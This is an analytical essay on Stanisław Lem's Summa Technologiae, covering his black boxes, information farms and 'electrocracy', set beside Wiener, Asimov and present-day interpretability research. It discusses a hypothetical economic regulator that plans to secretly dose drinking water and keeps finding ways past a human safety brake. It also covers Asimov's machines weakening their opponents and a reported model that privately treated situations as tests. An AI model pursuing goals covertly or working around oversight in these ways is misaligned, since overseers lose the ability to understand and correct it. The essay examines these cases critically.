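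Lem rejects the idea that a machine could give people a theory of society they would understand. Such a theory would contain an enormous number of variables, while every theory physicists have used contains few. It would be written in a language readers would first have to learn, and its equations might be too long for anyone to hold in their head. Even reading out the information in a single bacterium would take longer than the living bacterium needs to divide hundreds of times. The machine could simplify its theory, but Lem fears that every simplified version would still be too hard. He recalls a fairy tale in which a sage brings a king who wants knowledge a library on a herd of camels, then a hundred volumes on a mule, and finally a few large books carried by a slave. All of them are too complicated for the king.

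Lem acknowledges that this is a guess about theories nobody has seen ("I am afraid this will not be possible"). It is plausible for societies but need not hold for every subject, because a long search can end in a short answer that a person can check.

### Farming information

The farm takes the idea of growing further than the amplifier does, since an amplifier is at least a sort of brain. Lem starts from the fact that the brain regulates a huge number of variables in the body but manages very few when it thinks. Formal mathematics has limits too. Astronomers have no general formula for the motion of three or more bodies that attract each other, but the bodies move without any mathematics. An embryo also develops without it. Writing down all the chemical reactions involved would take more paper than would cover the land and oceans of the Earth, but anybody who only wants the organism can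 fertilise an egg and let it develop.

Lem proposes to let information grow as an egg does, and to let it cross-breed and mutate while something selects the results. He explains selection with a children's game. Each child gets a packet containing a cape in some shade of grey, puts it on and runs down a dark grey corridor while a marksman outside shoots peas through a window. Any child he hits counts as dead. The survivors put their capes back in the packets and hand them to the next group, so after a few rounds only dark grey capes remain. If a factory error produces some spotted capes, their wearers soon get hit, but if somebody hangs spotted wallpaper in the corridor, the spotted capes take over. The capes come to contain information about the corridor that nobody put there.

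In nature the organism best adapted to its surroundings survives, but on Lem's farm the survivor should be whatever best represents its surroundings. He explains the difference with a gravel riverbed and a barrier with round holes. The barrier lets only round stones through and so produces a kind of order, but the stones represent nothing except themselves. The selector has to be linked to the part of the world one wants to know about.

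The procedure would go like this:

1. Scientists choose a phenomenon and decide in the ordinary way which of its variables matter. They encode its starting state in several trillion large molecules, probably synthetic polymers, which then change and grow by attaching material from the liquid around them.
2. A device that Lem calls a sieve observes the real phenomenon and records its current state in other molecules.
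3. The two sets of molecules collide. A growing molecule whose state matches the record sticks to it, roughly as an antibody sticks to an antigen, and goes on to the next sieve. The rest drop out.
4. After many sieves, the remaining molecules have correctly predicted the whole course of the phenomenon. Scientists grow such models for every phenomenon of the class, and Lem imagines seven hundred million of them.
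5. A second generation of molecules then models the first, each leaving out some variables. A molecule that leaves out something important makes wrong predictions and disappears. If all the survivors have practically the same structure, that structure is a theory of the class.

Scientists could repeat the last step on theories instead of phenomena and get more and more general theories. Lem thought they could never reach the most general one, a "theory of everything that exists".

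Lem's farm improves on Ashby's amplifier, which starts from the greatest possible variety and filters it. The farm starts from limited variety that human knowledge has already shaped, so it avoids searching through 10^30 strings of nonsense. The second generation is the cleverest part of the scheme. It replaces the vague demand for a simpler theory with a test that requires no judgement, which treats a variable as irrelevant if the predictions are still correct without it.

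Nobody knows how to make the molecules. Lem compared himself to Liao Shi Ming, who taught the art of fighting dragons to a student who could not find a dragon. Lem also says that the farm's theories can be translated into a language humans understand, which is in tension with his fear in the fourth chapter that no simplified version of a machine's theory would be simple enough for people. He may have had easier subjects in mind, such as the motion of five bodies. But the farm was supposed to get science through the information barrier, and a theory that nobody can read would be more useful to engineers than to scientists.

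### Taube and the thinking machines that did not exist

In 1961 the American librarian Mortimer Taube attacked the effort to build intelligent machines in a book subtitled *The Myth of Thinking Machines*. One of his charges, which Lem quotes at length, was that cyberneticists had forgotten the subjunctive and treated machines that could be built as if they existed. According to Taube, they first say that a program is as good as a machine, apart from engineering details, then that a flow chart is as good as a program, and finally that the machine exists because someone could write the flow chart. He thought they had used this reasoning to claim that several famous devices existed, among them the perceptron of the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt.

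He also accused researchers of circular reasoning. A researcher builds a machine to simulate the brain without first describing the brain. He describes the machine, declares that its features are like the brain's, and then presents its brain-like behavior as a discovery.

Lem answered the first charge by pointing out that the perceptron existed, as did programs that played chess as well as an average player. He saw no reason to wait until a machine had beaten the last world champion before admitting that machines could play. Most people, he wrote, himself included, cannot play at an average level. This answers Taube's examples but does not defend Lem's own amplifier, which at that time was only a description of a possible machine, though Lem was careful to call it a hypothetical possibility.

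He accepted much of the second charge. A machine and a person can get the same result in different ways, so one should not draw conclusions about human psychology from a machine that does one task. But this barely weakens the black-box method, whose only purpose is to get results.

Taube also thought that no machine could have intuition. Lem replied with an experiment by the Russian researcher Tichomirov, who recorded the eye movements of chess players. A player's eyes stayed within a small part of the board when the opponent made the expected move, but ranged much more widely after a surprise. Just before a sudden idea, the player's eyes made a burst of very fast movements, though the player didn't know an idea was coming. Lem concluded that inspiration only feels sudden, and that the brain has been collecting information at top speed beforehand. If so, intuition is a process that a machine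 might carry out. The experiment supports that reading, but it shows only where the players looked, not what their brains did with what they saw.

To grow such a mind, Lem preferred a device that works "more or less" to one that runs on strict logic. Animals had to act on incomplete information long before anybody studied logic, so he reasoned that approximate devices must have evolved more easily. One example was the perceptron, which had a crude retina and a set of artificial neurons with random connections, and learned to recognise simple shapes such as digits and letters using a fairly simple algorithm. Lem said that it could not recognise a face, that it was no more like a brain than a digital computer was, and that a digital computer could simulate it. But he thought that future perceptrons might bring engineers closer to understanding intuition.

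### How the forecast has fared

In *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop* (2026), Tom Brown calls this passage astounding for 1964, when programming machines with explicit rules looked more promising. He argues that Lem expected engineers to evolve machine intelligence rather than design it, and so anticipated deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data.

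The date is doubtful, because a few pages later Lem mentions the lifts and underground trains that stopped in Manhattan "a few years ago" when the electricity failed. That must be the blackout of November 1965, so he wrote at least part of this section after the first edition, and the perceptrons may be a late addition too. His real achievement was to back the approach, since he did not invent it and was reporting a device that already existed. In 1969 the American researchers Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on the limits of perceptrons that turned many people away from them, but the hopeful sentence was still in the 1974 edition.

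Brown is right on the main point. Jermyn, introducing two papers by the AI company Anthropic in 2025, wrote that humans train language models on data rather than programming them directly, and that the models learn their own strategies during training. Engineers had no theory of how to write essays or computer code, but they produced machines that do both and judged them by their results.

Lem was wrong about the material and about mathematics. Trained networks run on digital electronics, which he thought engineers might have to leave behind, and not on ciliates or polymers. Training is a long calculation in which the computer repeatedly works out how a small change in each connection strength would affect the error, then adjusts them all. As on the farm, what stays depends on correct prediction. But no molecules compete, and the method depends on the formal mathematics that Lem had hoped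 to get around.

Lem was also wrong about whether anyone would want to look inside such machines. He wrote that the designer would not know what function connects the inputs to the outputs, mainly "because it will not be necessary". He foresaw that these black boxes could do harm, but he did not conclude that engineers would have to study how they work. Engineers now work hard to do so. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of its models, need to find the causes of misbehaviour, such as attacks by models on real computer systems, and to catch it as it happens.

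According to the same update, the team's main aim used to be a full understanding of the mechanisms in neural networks, but over the past year it has turned to work that could help with safety within about 18 months. This change suggests that there is still far to go. Smith (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, described a similar move at Google DeepMind, from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems the team could solve directly.

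Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives an example of partial understanding. Researchers asked a model for the colour of grass and found two internal features that seemed to stand for green. Suppressing one changed the answer from green to red, but suppressing the other had no effect on it. The second feature concerned the numerical codes for colours in computing, and suppressing it changed the answer to a question about the code for green. The team then made ten groups of similar-looking features and asked a language model to pick the one in each group that affected the answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5, it scored 0.457 with the usual descriptions and 0.355 with the best information available.

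Another method translates a network's inner states directly into English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe another's internal numbers in words, and a third to reconstruct the numbers from the description. The more accurate the reconstruction, the more information about the numbers the description must contain. In a pre-release check of one of Anthropic's models, the method revealed cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. Lem had not expected that one black box might help people to read another, though they then have to trust the translation.

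Today's models also differ from Lem's jumper in that many of them write out their reasoning before they answer, and being able to read it has helped researchers. That advantage may be shrinking. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, a recent Anthropic model, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing down the steps, as Lem wanted his amplifier to do.

There is some evidence that neural networks are less opaque than most people think. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata reports on the open model Qwen3-32B. He counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and estimates that about 90 per cent of these have one main job and only 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023 a project he had started at OpenAI could explain about 1.7 per cent of neurons by its most generous measure.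 He calls his view a working hypothesis and says that the figures depend on what one counts as a single job. The pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) replied in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the big companies knows whether the result applies to their unpublished designs, but thought that at least some of it would. Even if it all does, knowing what each neuron responds to is still some way from predicting what billions of them will do together, just as biologists who can name many of the genes in a fertilised egg still have to wait to see what grows.

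## The danger Lem saw in 1964: regulators that do harm without knowing it

The designer of a black box judges it by its results, so he needs a way to tell good results from bad ones. This is easy when the machine solves equations, but Lem thought it would be very hard when the machine ran a factory or an economy, because nobody would have thought to measure many of its results. He discusses this in two parts of *Summa*'s fourth chapter, "The Morality of Homeostats" and "The Dangers of Electrocracy". Electrocracy is his word for the rule of a society or economy by a machine regulator that nobody understands.

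Both passages probably date from the first edition. Lem describes the thalidomide scandal, which broke in 1961, as recent, and he writes as if the US Congress were still blocking President Kennedy's plan for public health insurance. Congress passed a version of it in 1965.

### Beer's steel mill

Lem begins with a plan by Stafford Beer, whom he took for an American. Beer was British and headed a research group at United Steel in Sheffield. In June 1960 he presented a design for a "cybernetic factory" at a University of Illinois symposium. Lem's bibliography lists two other papers from the symposium volume, which also contains Ashby's *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962), so Lem probably read Beer's paper there.

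Many people at the time expected automatic factories in which machines controlled other machines. According to the sociologist Andrew Pickering's *The Science of the Unknowable* (2006), Beer compared such a factory to a dog whose nervous system has been cut below the brain. The dog keeps its reflexes but cannot learn, and the factory would not survive a large change in its market. Beer wanted to add a homeostat to act as the factory's brain. One machine would collect figures on the plant and its market and find patterns in them, and another would turn decisions into orders. The homeostat would sit between these two machines and keep rearranging itself until the factory and its surroundings reached a balance.

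Beer simulated this factory but never built it. According to *The Cybernetic Brain*, Pickering's history of British cybernetics, Beer had built none of the three machines by 1960. At the Templeborough Rolling Mills, clerks followed his team's procedures to reduce nineteen kinds of data, such as tons of steel bought, to twelve daily measures, and human managers did the work of the brain. To replace the managers, Beer tried water fleas that had swallowed iron filings, much like the ciliates in Lem's aquarium, and later a whole pond, including a leech. Nobody could read the intermediate results of such a computer, but this did not bother him, because a factory only needs to use the answer.

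The brain was to run the company "under the evolutionary criterion of survival". Lem reports that some experts found the model lacking in "religion", and he took up their objection. An organism has no measure of value except its own survival, and biologists do not call a hungry predator evil. Lem asked whether a steel mill that works on the same principle may devour its competitors, and whether it should maximise production or profit. If new technology made steel unnecessary, the survival criterion might lead the mill to produce plastics instead, and what should guide that choice is unclear.

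Beer's answer was that a board of private owners would make the most general decisions, and the brain would simply carry them out in the best way. Lem thought this only appeared to remove the moral questions from the brain. If the board asks for the most efficient mill possible, the brain will make moral decisions that the board has not made, such as dismissing workers or cutting their pay whenever efficiency requires it.

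The owners could make the box consult them each time, for instance before it bankrupts a competitor, but that would defeat the purpose of the mill, which was built to regulate itself. The box also has no way of showing the owners what each step will do to society. If they leave it alone, several such mills belonging to different firms may compete for survival, and one might do its job so well that it bankrupts all the others and brings down the country's economy.

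A designer could also write moral rules into the box. Lem compared morality to geometry, where everything depends on the axioms one accepts. Babylonian society honoured its temple prostitutes, for instance, while modern societies condemn prostitution. The rules in the program are therefore the box's "axiomatic kernel", and people have to choose them. But a rule prevents only the harm it covers. If the kernel includes labour law, the box will treat its workers better, but it may then do more harm to rival firms or to steel producers abroad. A box that considered the interests of both workers and competitors would be a different device, and a less efficient producer. It seems to follow, though Lem does not say so, that firms using the kinder box would tend to lose business to firms using the more efficient one.

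### The regulator of the whole economy

One remedy, which Lem thought possible in theory, is to put a more powerful black box in charge of all the others and program it to enforce labour law, fair competition and full employment. But it would have to make mistakes to learn from them, and it might lead the country through a series of terrible crises before it learned to avoid them. It might also report that its instructions conflict, since automation raises unemployment unless somebody pays to retrain the workers. Even with far more knowledge than all the economists of capitalism together, it would still act on partial knowledge.

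In Lem's main example, a regulator has finally balanced the economy at a high standard of living. Its forecasting part finds that the population is growing too fast, so living standards will start to fall next year, or in thirty years. The regulator also receives information about a chemical that is harmless to health but reduces the number of days a year on which women can conceive from more than a hundred to a few. It decides to add tiny doses to the drinking water. The plan works only if it stays secret, because people who knew about it would drink from rivers and wells.

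Lem supposes that the designers foresaw such a plan. Their program makes the regulator publish every change it intends, and a human advisory body can stop a change with a "safety brake". The advisers learn about the chemical and stop the plan. But the population is still growing, so the regulator looks for another way to slow it. It may encourage late marriage or make small families financially attractive. If that is not enough, it will try less direct methods.

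Suppose a medicine against tooth decay causes a gene to mutate. The mutated gene lowers fertility only in combination with a second one, caused by a baldness medicine that men have been taking for some time. The regulator detects that population growth falls as use of the tooth medicine rises. It has no information about genes, but the correlation is enough for its purpose, so it promotes the medicine in every way it can. The two mutated genes spread and combine more often, and the population grows more slowly.

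In this story, the regulator openly reports the correlation to the advisers, whose scientists test the tooth medicine on animals. The animals are not taking medicine for baldness, so the tests find no effect on fertility and the advisers have no reason to use the brake. Lem insists that the regulator is a device that looks for statistical connections among an enormous number of social phenomena, not an "electronic Satan", and that it does not know what it is doing.

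He adds that people might discover, a hundred years later, that the regulator had brought prosperity but also given every sixth child a short tail, a harm no designer would think to write a rule against. Or they might find that intelligence had fallen generally, because intelligent people make the regulator's work harder and it would act to reduce their number.

Lem's genetics is imprecise. He calls the genes recessive, but a recessive gene normally shows its effect when a person inherits two copies of it, and his example needs two different genes. Natural selection would also work against the combination, because people who carry it have fewer children, so the effect would probably fade if patients stopped taking the medicines. The regulator might need decades of records to notice the correlation, because the two genes would usually come together in the patients' descendants.

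Arithmetic also supports Lem's point that people could easily miss the effect. If one person in ten carries each gene, and the two occur independently, only one in a hundred carries both (0.1 × 0.1), so an early trial could find almost nothing even if the scientists tested people instead of animals. If half the population carries each gene, one person in four carries both.

### Why the safeguards fail

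A disclosure rule can reveal only what the machine represents. Lem's regulator has figures on medicines and births but nothing on genes. Even if it published everything it had, the advisers would not find a statement that the two medicines together lower fertility.

The safety brake fails because the advisers do not know when to use it. Lem thought most cases would be far less clear than the chemical in the water. If the advisers used the brake too often, the regulator would no longer regulate and society would fall into chaos. He also questioned whose interests they would represent. In the United States, he wrote, such a body would block free health care and pensions, as Congress had blocked Kennedy. He was wrong about pensions, which had existed there since the 1930s.

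Ashby's law of requisite variety suggests why a few human advisers could not keep up. As Pickering describes it, the law holds that a controller succeeds only if it can take up as many different states as its surroundings can. Ashby's first homeostats had 25 settings each, and one of them might fail against a machine with twice as many. Lem accepted the principle and wrote that only a very complex regulator can cope with a very complex system. People would build the regulator because an economy is too complicated for a committee to manage, but the committee would then have to judge the regulator's work.

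Each use of the brake also changes what the regulator tries next. People who object to any hidden reduction in births will stop every such method they understand, which leaves the methods they don't. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because the regulator only has to keep looking for methods that still work.

However, Lem understates how much warning the advisers in the example have. They know from the regulator that births fall as use of the tooth medicine rises, but they trust the animal tests instead. They could have compared the families of people who took the medicine with those of people who did not, or stopped the campaign until somebody had explained the correlation. A rule against promoting anything whose effects nobody could explain would have prevented this harm. But it would also have stopped much useful regulation, as would any other rule that made the advisers use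 the brake very often.

Lem cites thalidomide as evidence that his story is plausible. Doctors prescribed this sedative to pregnant women, and thousands of children were born with malformed limbs before anybody traced the cause. No machine was involved, so the case shows that people also do great harm without knowing it. Lem concedes that managers, too, often cannot foresee the distant effects of their decisions. The regulator is more dangerous because it searches for anything that moves its target, so it would find and spread side effects that a careless drug company produces only by accident.

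### Wiener's warning

Lem credits the point about unforeseen consequences to Norbert Wiener, who gave it a separate chapter in the second edition of *Cybernetics* (1961). There Wiener answers people who say that learning machines pose no new danger because their owners can always turn them off. He argues that the owners can do this in time only if they know the danger point has come, and having built the machine does not guarantee that they will know.

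Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) had already explained this with a medical example. A patient with ataxia may have good muscles but be unable to stand up, because he cannot sense his body's position. Lem's advisers similarly have a working brake but lack the information they need to know when to use it.

Wiener also feared that machines would carry out their instructions too literally. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner might go bankrupt from a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In a W. W. Jacobs story, a man wishes on a magic monkey's paw for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener concluded that people had better be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire.

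Lem went further. His regulator's purpose, a high standard of living, looks harmless, and its designers have added sensible restrictions. They arguably stated their purpose incompletely, since they also wanted children without tails, but nobody could list in advance everything that people would mind losing. Wiener's remedy therefore cannot be enough for a machine with so many ways of acting. Wiener himself worried about leaving decisions to an "inexorable machine" in *God & Golem, Inc.*, published in the same year as *Summa*. In a passage quoted by Brain Pickings, he says that people must ask such a machine the right questions in advance, without fully understanding how it works. In Lem's example, the right question would have been whether a medicine for teeth might interact with a medicine for baldness.

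The two men also differed about speed. Wiener thought one of the main dangers was that machines act much faster than people can think. He pointed to checkers programs that could beat their own programmers after ten to twenty hours of learning. Lem's regulator can do its damage over a century, so slowing it down would not help much. Lem's case is stronger in one respect because it does not depend on how fast computers become.

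By 1964 Lem was thus building an argument on the warnings that, in Majewski's view, he had ignored in *Dialogues*.

### Lem's case against machine rule

Lem gives three reasons why a black box would fail as the ruler of a society. The first is that a regulator can choose only among the states that a system is capable of, just as evolution can produce large animals or agile ones but no whale as agile as a flea. Capitalist economies tend to swing between boom and slump, and the cure might be one that the owners would never accept. Lem imagines how the owners of Beer's steel mill would react if its brain decided to nationalise industry or halve their profits. If private property is untouchable, the regulator has fewer options, and force may be the only way left to keep the society stable. Lem compares the result to a collapsing building held up by iron clamps, and says tyranny and fascism arose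 this way.

His next reason is secrecy. A regulator gives each part of a system only the information that the part needs to do its job. This works for a liver, but people want to know about the society they live in as well as their own duties. Lem calls rule by hidden decisions "cryptocracy" and thinks that a ruling machine would always tend towards it. Starting with a new, better-designed society would not solve the problem, because the society's goals might match the regulator's at first but could later change and conflict with them.

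Finally, a society has more freedom than any organism or even biological evolution. It can change its whole system suddenly, and it can decide whether to explore space or redesign the human body. A machine that keeps a given system stable is therefore different from one that may replace it with another. People want to choose their system themselves, so Lem calls machine regulation of social systems "possible yet undesirable".

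Lem applies all this to capitalism. But a single authority that ran the economy and did not explain its decisions was much more familiar in Poland than in the United States, and Polish readers may well have noticed the resemblance. Lem had already discussed the failures of central planning in the seventh of his *Dialogues*.

Lem accepted the machines for separate economic and administrative tasks, and he wanted scientists to use black boxes as models for studying how societies work. He thought most societies, especially primitive ones, had imposed far too many rules, and this "cybernetic sociology" might find the right number for a given society. But the decision and the plan of action "should always remain in human hands".

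In an endnote to the seventh chapter, Lem extends this to information farms. People can learn from a farm what is possible, but not which possibility to want. Lem says that leaving that choice to an electronic ruler would be physically possible but "unacceptable for nonphysical reasons". This is close to Kołakowski's view that no technique can settle questions of value, and it shows that Lem did not believe every problem has a technical solution.

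### Better models and smaller boxes

Lem's regulator does harm because it follows correlations without knowing their causes. Elsewhere in the chapter, Lem jokes that the stars come out every evening when he starts to make scrambled eggs, though his cooking has nothing to do with it. The correlation in the fertility example is sounder, because the tooth medicine does help to lower the birth rate, but the regulator doesn't know how.

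A regulator that modelled causes would avoid this particular problem. If its model included genes and the way the two medicines act on them, it could predict the drop in fertility and explain it. The rule of disclosure would then require it to tell the advisers, who could use the brake. Lem's claim that the box "does not have to know" the causes applies to one kind of machine, and we can learn little about other kinds from his example.

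Better knowledge of causes would not remove the problem. A thousand medicines can be combined in 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, so no regulator could test them all on people. Beer went further and argued that no analytic model could ever be adequate for a system as complex as a company. According to *The Cybernetic Brain*, his solution was to have a model keep measuring its own success and correct its predictions accordingly. This improves only the predictions the model already makes, so a regulator that forecast births but not tails could correct itself for a century without detecting any tails.

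Lem describes a simple device with the same weakness, a mechanical tortoise taken from a book by the Soviet cyberneticist Alexey Ivakhnenko. The tortoise has no senses, only a gauge of how well it is working. If heat or vibration disturbs any part of it, the gauge drops and the tortoise wanders until it finds a better place. It can avoid dangers that its designer never imagined, but not dangers whose damage appears only later, such as radioactivity.

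In the drinking water episode, the regulator can foresee that people will go to the wells if it tells them the truth, so it must have some model of human behaviour, even if only a statistical one. This fits poorly with Lem's insistence that the regulator does not know what it is doing. A regulator with a full model of causes would know about the harm, and the rule of disclosure would then protect people only if the machine obeyed it. Lem considers only regulators that do not know about the harm they do.

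The argument also depends partly on giving one box so much power. A machine that regulated only the price of steel could not promote a medicine or change the age at which people marry. If several regions had separate regulators, people could compare them and might notice that births were falling only where everyone took the tooth medicine. Dividing the power would make some harms smaller and easier to find, but it would not prevent them all. Lem introduced the single ruler to solve a problem that separate boxes had caused, in which each steel mill did its own job and none measured the national economy they were ruining together.

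Lem's solution was to grant such machines "limited yet extensive power" in particular fields, but he does not say where the limit should lie. Human decisions might not have prevented the harm in his main example. The advisers were human, they had seen the regulator's report, and they could have stopped the tooth medicine. If the machine had only recommended the medicine and a minister had approved it after the same animal tests, the same children would have inherited the same genes. Keeping decisions in human hands protects people's right to choose their own goals and lets them reverse a policy once they discover what it has done, but it does not help them discover it.

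## Lem's case against the robot as an artificial person

Lem insisted that the regulator that spread a harmful medicine was not an "electronic Satan". His general argument, given in "Scientific Myths", part of *Summa*'s fourth chapter, was that the artificial human being and the machine that rebels against its makers are both legends that cybernetics took over from the Middle Ages.

### Mercury into gold

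Lem writes that every science has a mythology of hopes and guesses that later turn out to be wrong. Classical mechanics had Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the position and motion of every atom and can therefore calculate the whole future. The myth of cybernetics is the homunculus, the artificial little man of alchemical legend. Philosophers and cyberneticists had argued for years about whether anyone could build a copy of the human mind, and Lem thought the dispute was pointless.

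Lem compared building an artificial person to another of the alchemists' projects, turning mercury into gold. A nineteenth-century scientist would have called this impossible. A twentieth-century physicist knows how to do it but has no interest in it, because atomic research led to nuclear energy, which is worth far more than gold and which no alchemist had imagined. Lem expected the same to happen with the artificial brain. When someone asks whether engineers will be able to build an exact electronic copy of a living brain, his imaginary expert answers, "Most certainly it will, but no one is going to do it."

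Lem thought that people who denied that artificial people could be built were trying to defend human superiority. This defence would make sense only if somebody planned to replace humans throughout civilisation, and he knew of no such plan. He thought the real aim of cybernetics was to build systems of any complexity. Since the human body is one such system, people would also gain more control over their own bodies, and might slow or even reverse ageing. He concluded, "There will be no artificial people because it is unnecessary to have them."

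The comparison with gold supports this only if artificial people, like artificial gold, cost more than they are worth. Turning mercury into gold is unprofitable, but a company might well profit from selling artificial servants or companions. Some researchers also wanted to do what Lem said nobody would do. In *Artificial instinct*, a study of Lem's robots, the philosopher Zebrowski (2021) argues that the main goal of artificial intelligence research has always been to replicate the human mind. She cites the English mathematician Alan Turing, whose 1950 test asks whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation, and the Americans Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wanted machines with the same scope of intelligence as people. Lem could have replied that these researchers wanted human abilities and not whole human beings, which is a fair distinction but makes his forecast much less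 striking.

Lem also abandoned the first half of the expert's answer. In interviews in 2005, the year before he died, he said truly intelligent robots were undesirable and impossible to build.

### The Electronic Antichrist

Lem dismissed the legend of the machines' revolt as firmly as that of the homunculus. He traced it to a "satanic" myth and promised that no intelligence amplifier would turn into an "Electronic Antichrist". He thought both legends depended on the mistaken assumption that whatever thinks must think like a human being.

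Lem admitted that nobody knew whether machines would show a personality once they passed some threshold of complexity. If they did, he expected it to differ from a human personality as much as a human body differs from a microfusion cell. He also expected surprises and dangers that nobody could yet imagine. The regulator was one of his attempts to anticipate some of them.

Lem's argument rules out motives for revolt such as pride and resentment, but it does not rule out conflict. His regulator bears no grudge against the advisers who block its plans to lower the birth rate, but it keeps trying. People who wanted large families would find it just as hard to deal with as a resentful machine.

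Later in the fourth chapter of *Summa*, Lem proposes to study religion by building homeostats that can choose their own goals and watching which beliefs they develop. He thinks that such a machine, if it grew up among religious people, would adopt their faith and demand the same rights as other believers. It would have learned this from the people around it, as a child does, without its builders planning it. This weakens his claim in "Scientific Myths", because a machine that nobody designed as an artificial person could still pick up a good deal of human character. Today's language models, which learn from enormous quantities of human writing, are closer to this machine than to the microfusion cell.

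### The cosmic gramophone

A machine that behaves like a person raises the question of whether it is conscious. Lem thought engineers would not ask this, because they care only whether a machine works, so if machines ever became conscious, it would be by accident. But he thought the answer mattered, because scrapping a conscious machine when repairs cost too much would mean destroying a person, whereas nobody minds scrapping a gramophone, even one playing a record of a voice that cries "Oh, please, save my life!"

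Lem starts from Turing's test and says that the only way to tell the two apart is to talk to them. He then imagines two machines that might pass. One is a digital computer as complex as the brain, with a memory and a great many feedback loops. The other is a gramophone as big as a planet, with a hundred trillion recorded answers that cover every question anybody is likely to ask. The gramophone understands nothing, since the sound of a question just sets off the matching record. But if behaviour alone decides the matter, it seems the gramophone must be conscious too, which Lem considers nonsense.

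Lem's solution is to question the gramophone more cleverly. The examiner tells it a joke over the telephone, and it plays the laugh its designer recorded for that joke. Later the examiner asks it to repeat the joke in its own words. To prepare for this, the designer would have had to record whole conversations as well as single answers, and Lem doubts that the records would fit inside the solar system.

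He gives no calculation, but he is right. Suppose the examiner chooses each remark from only 1,000 possibilities. Four remarks allow 1,000^4 = 10^12 different conversations, which the gramophone could still cover. A fifth remark brings the number to 10^15, ten times the number of records the gramophone has. Twenty remarks allow 10^60 conversations, about a thousand times the number of atoms in the solar system.

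The designer therefore has to give the machine a memory so that it can repeat the joke. The examiner next asks the same question in different words, "Was it nice outside yesterday?" and then "Did you have beautiful weather yesterday?", and the designer has to make the machine recognise that they mean the same thing. After many such repairs, the gramophone can reason and connect facts, and it has become an ordinary thinking machine.

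Lem now supposes that the designer never altered a machine but built a new one each time and sent the old one to a museum, which ends up with ten thousand models. He asks which of them was the first to be conscious. Model 7,852 laughs at a joke but can say only that it was funny, while model 9,973 can explain why. The ability to explain a joke cannot be the dividing line, since many people laugh at jokes they cannot explain. Lem concludes that the first model has no consciousness, the last has it fully, and those in between have more and more of it, so it is useless to look for exactly where it begins. He compares this to the way a disease or a surgeon's knife gradually weakens consciousness in a living brain.

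The American philosopher Ned Block described a similar machine in 1981 and used it to argue that intelligence depends on how a machine produces its answers, not only on the answers themselves. Lem would have agreed about the gramophone. But he thought a hard enough test would force the designer to build the right kind of machine, so for practical purposes the examiner can trust a long conversation.

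The museum does not prove that consciousness comes in degrees. Water warms gradually but boils at a definite temperature, and consciousness might begin at one particular model even if no examiner could find it. Lem also arranges the models by skill, although he has just said that the question is whether a machine is conscious, not whether it is bright. He needs consciousness to increase with skill, but he gives no reason why it should. The safer conclusion is that conversation cannot show where consciousness begins, whether or not it begins at a definite point.

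The robot of popular fiction is usually either an appliance or a person in a metal body. Most of the machines in Lem's museum are neither. He adds that a thinking machine need not be in one place. Its parts could stand in Moscow, Paris, Melbourne and Yokohama, joined by telephone lines, and its consciousness would be only partly in each city.

### Servants, rebels and the Three Laws

Lem thought that most science fiction ignored such possibilities. He made the case at length in *Fantastyka i futurologia* ("Science Fiction and Futurology", 1970), which discusses more than 400 writers and has a chapter on robots and people. A shorter essay, "Robots in Science Fiction", appeared in English in 1971 in Bruce Gillespie's fan magazine *SF Commentary 19*, among other places.

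The word "robot" comes from *R.U.R.* (1920), a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek in which factory-made artificial workers do humanity's labour and then exterminate humanity. Many later writers reused the rebellion. According to Encyclopedia.com's *I, Robot*, the American writer Isaac Asimov was bored with plots in which robots destroy their creators, and he wrote his first robot story, "Robbie", at nineteen. In "Runaround" (1942) he set out his Three Laws of Robotics. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two.

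Lem wrote in the essay that he could forgive Asimov several things but not these laws, because they gave a false picture of what is possible. In the old legends the artificial man was wicked, and Asimov reversed this by having engineers condemn the robot to be good for ever. Lem thought this was logically impossible for an intelligent machine. In his view, intelligence includes the ability to change one's own program to suit goals one has set oneself, so a robot that could never become dangerous would have to be rather stupid.

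Lem's argument goes too far, because a machine may be able to rewrite its program and have no wish to. Parents who love their children would not take a pill that made them stop, and a robot that cared about human safety would have the same reason not to change that part of itself. But its builders could not be sure that the care would last, since the robot might damage it by mistake while changing something else. Lem's argument therefore counts against the permanent guarantee that Asimov's engineers offer their customers, but not against the possibility of a reliable robot.

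*Summa* contains a better argument, although Lem does not mention Asimov there. A rule against harming people covers only the harm that a machine can recognise. The regulator that promotes the tooth medicine could follow all three laws, because it does not recognise the harm it is doing.

Asimov saw this difficulty before Lem did. In *The Naked Sun* (1957), a detective points out that the First Law covers only harm that a robot knows about, so a murderer can divide a poisoning between two robots, neither of which understands what it is helping to do. Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) is closer still to Lem's electrocracy. Machines run the world economy and deliberately cause small losses to weaken people who oppose them. They are protecting humanity as the First Law requires, and nobody can check whether they are right. The main difference is that Asimov's machines know what they are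 doing. His heroine finds this reassuring, but Lem probably would not have.

Asimov wrote the stories to create puzzles from the laws, not to show that the laws would work. Rules that never failed would have given him few puzzles. In "Runaround", a robot on Mercury has a casually worded order to fetch selenium from a pool surrounded by danger. The order draws it forward and the rule about protecting itself drives it back, so it runs in circles while the two men who sent it run out of time.

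Roger Clarke, who has written on Asimov's laws of robotics and information technology, reports that Joseph Engelberger, who built the first industrial robot, traced his fascination with robots to reading Asimov as a teenager. Clarke also quotes Asimov's remark that many writers of robot stories take the laws for granted and expect their readers to do the same. Asimov was proud of this, but Lem could have used it as evidence that the genre's writers copied one another.

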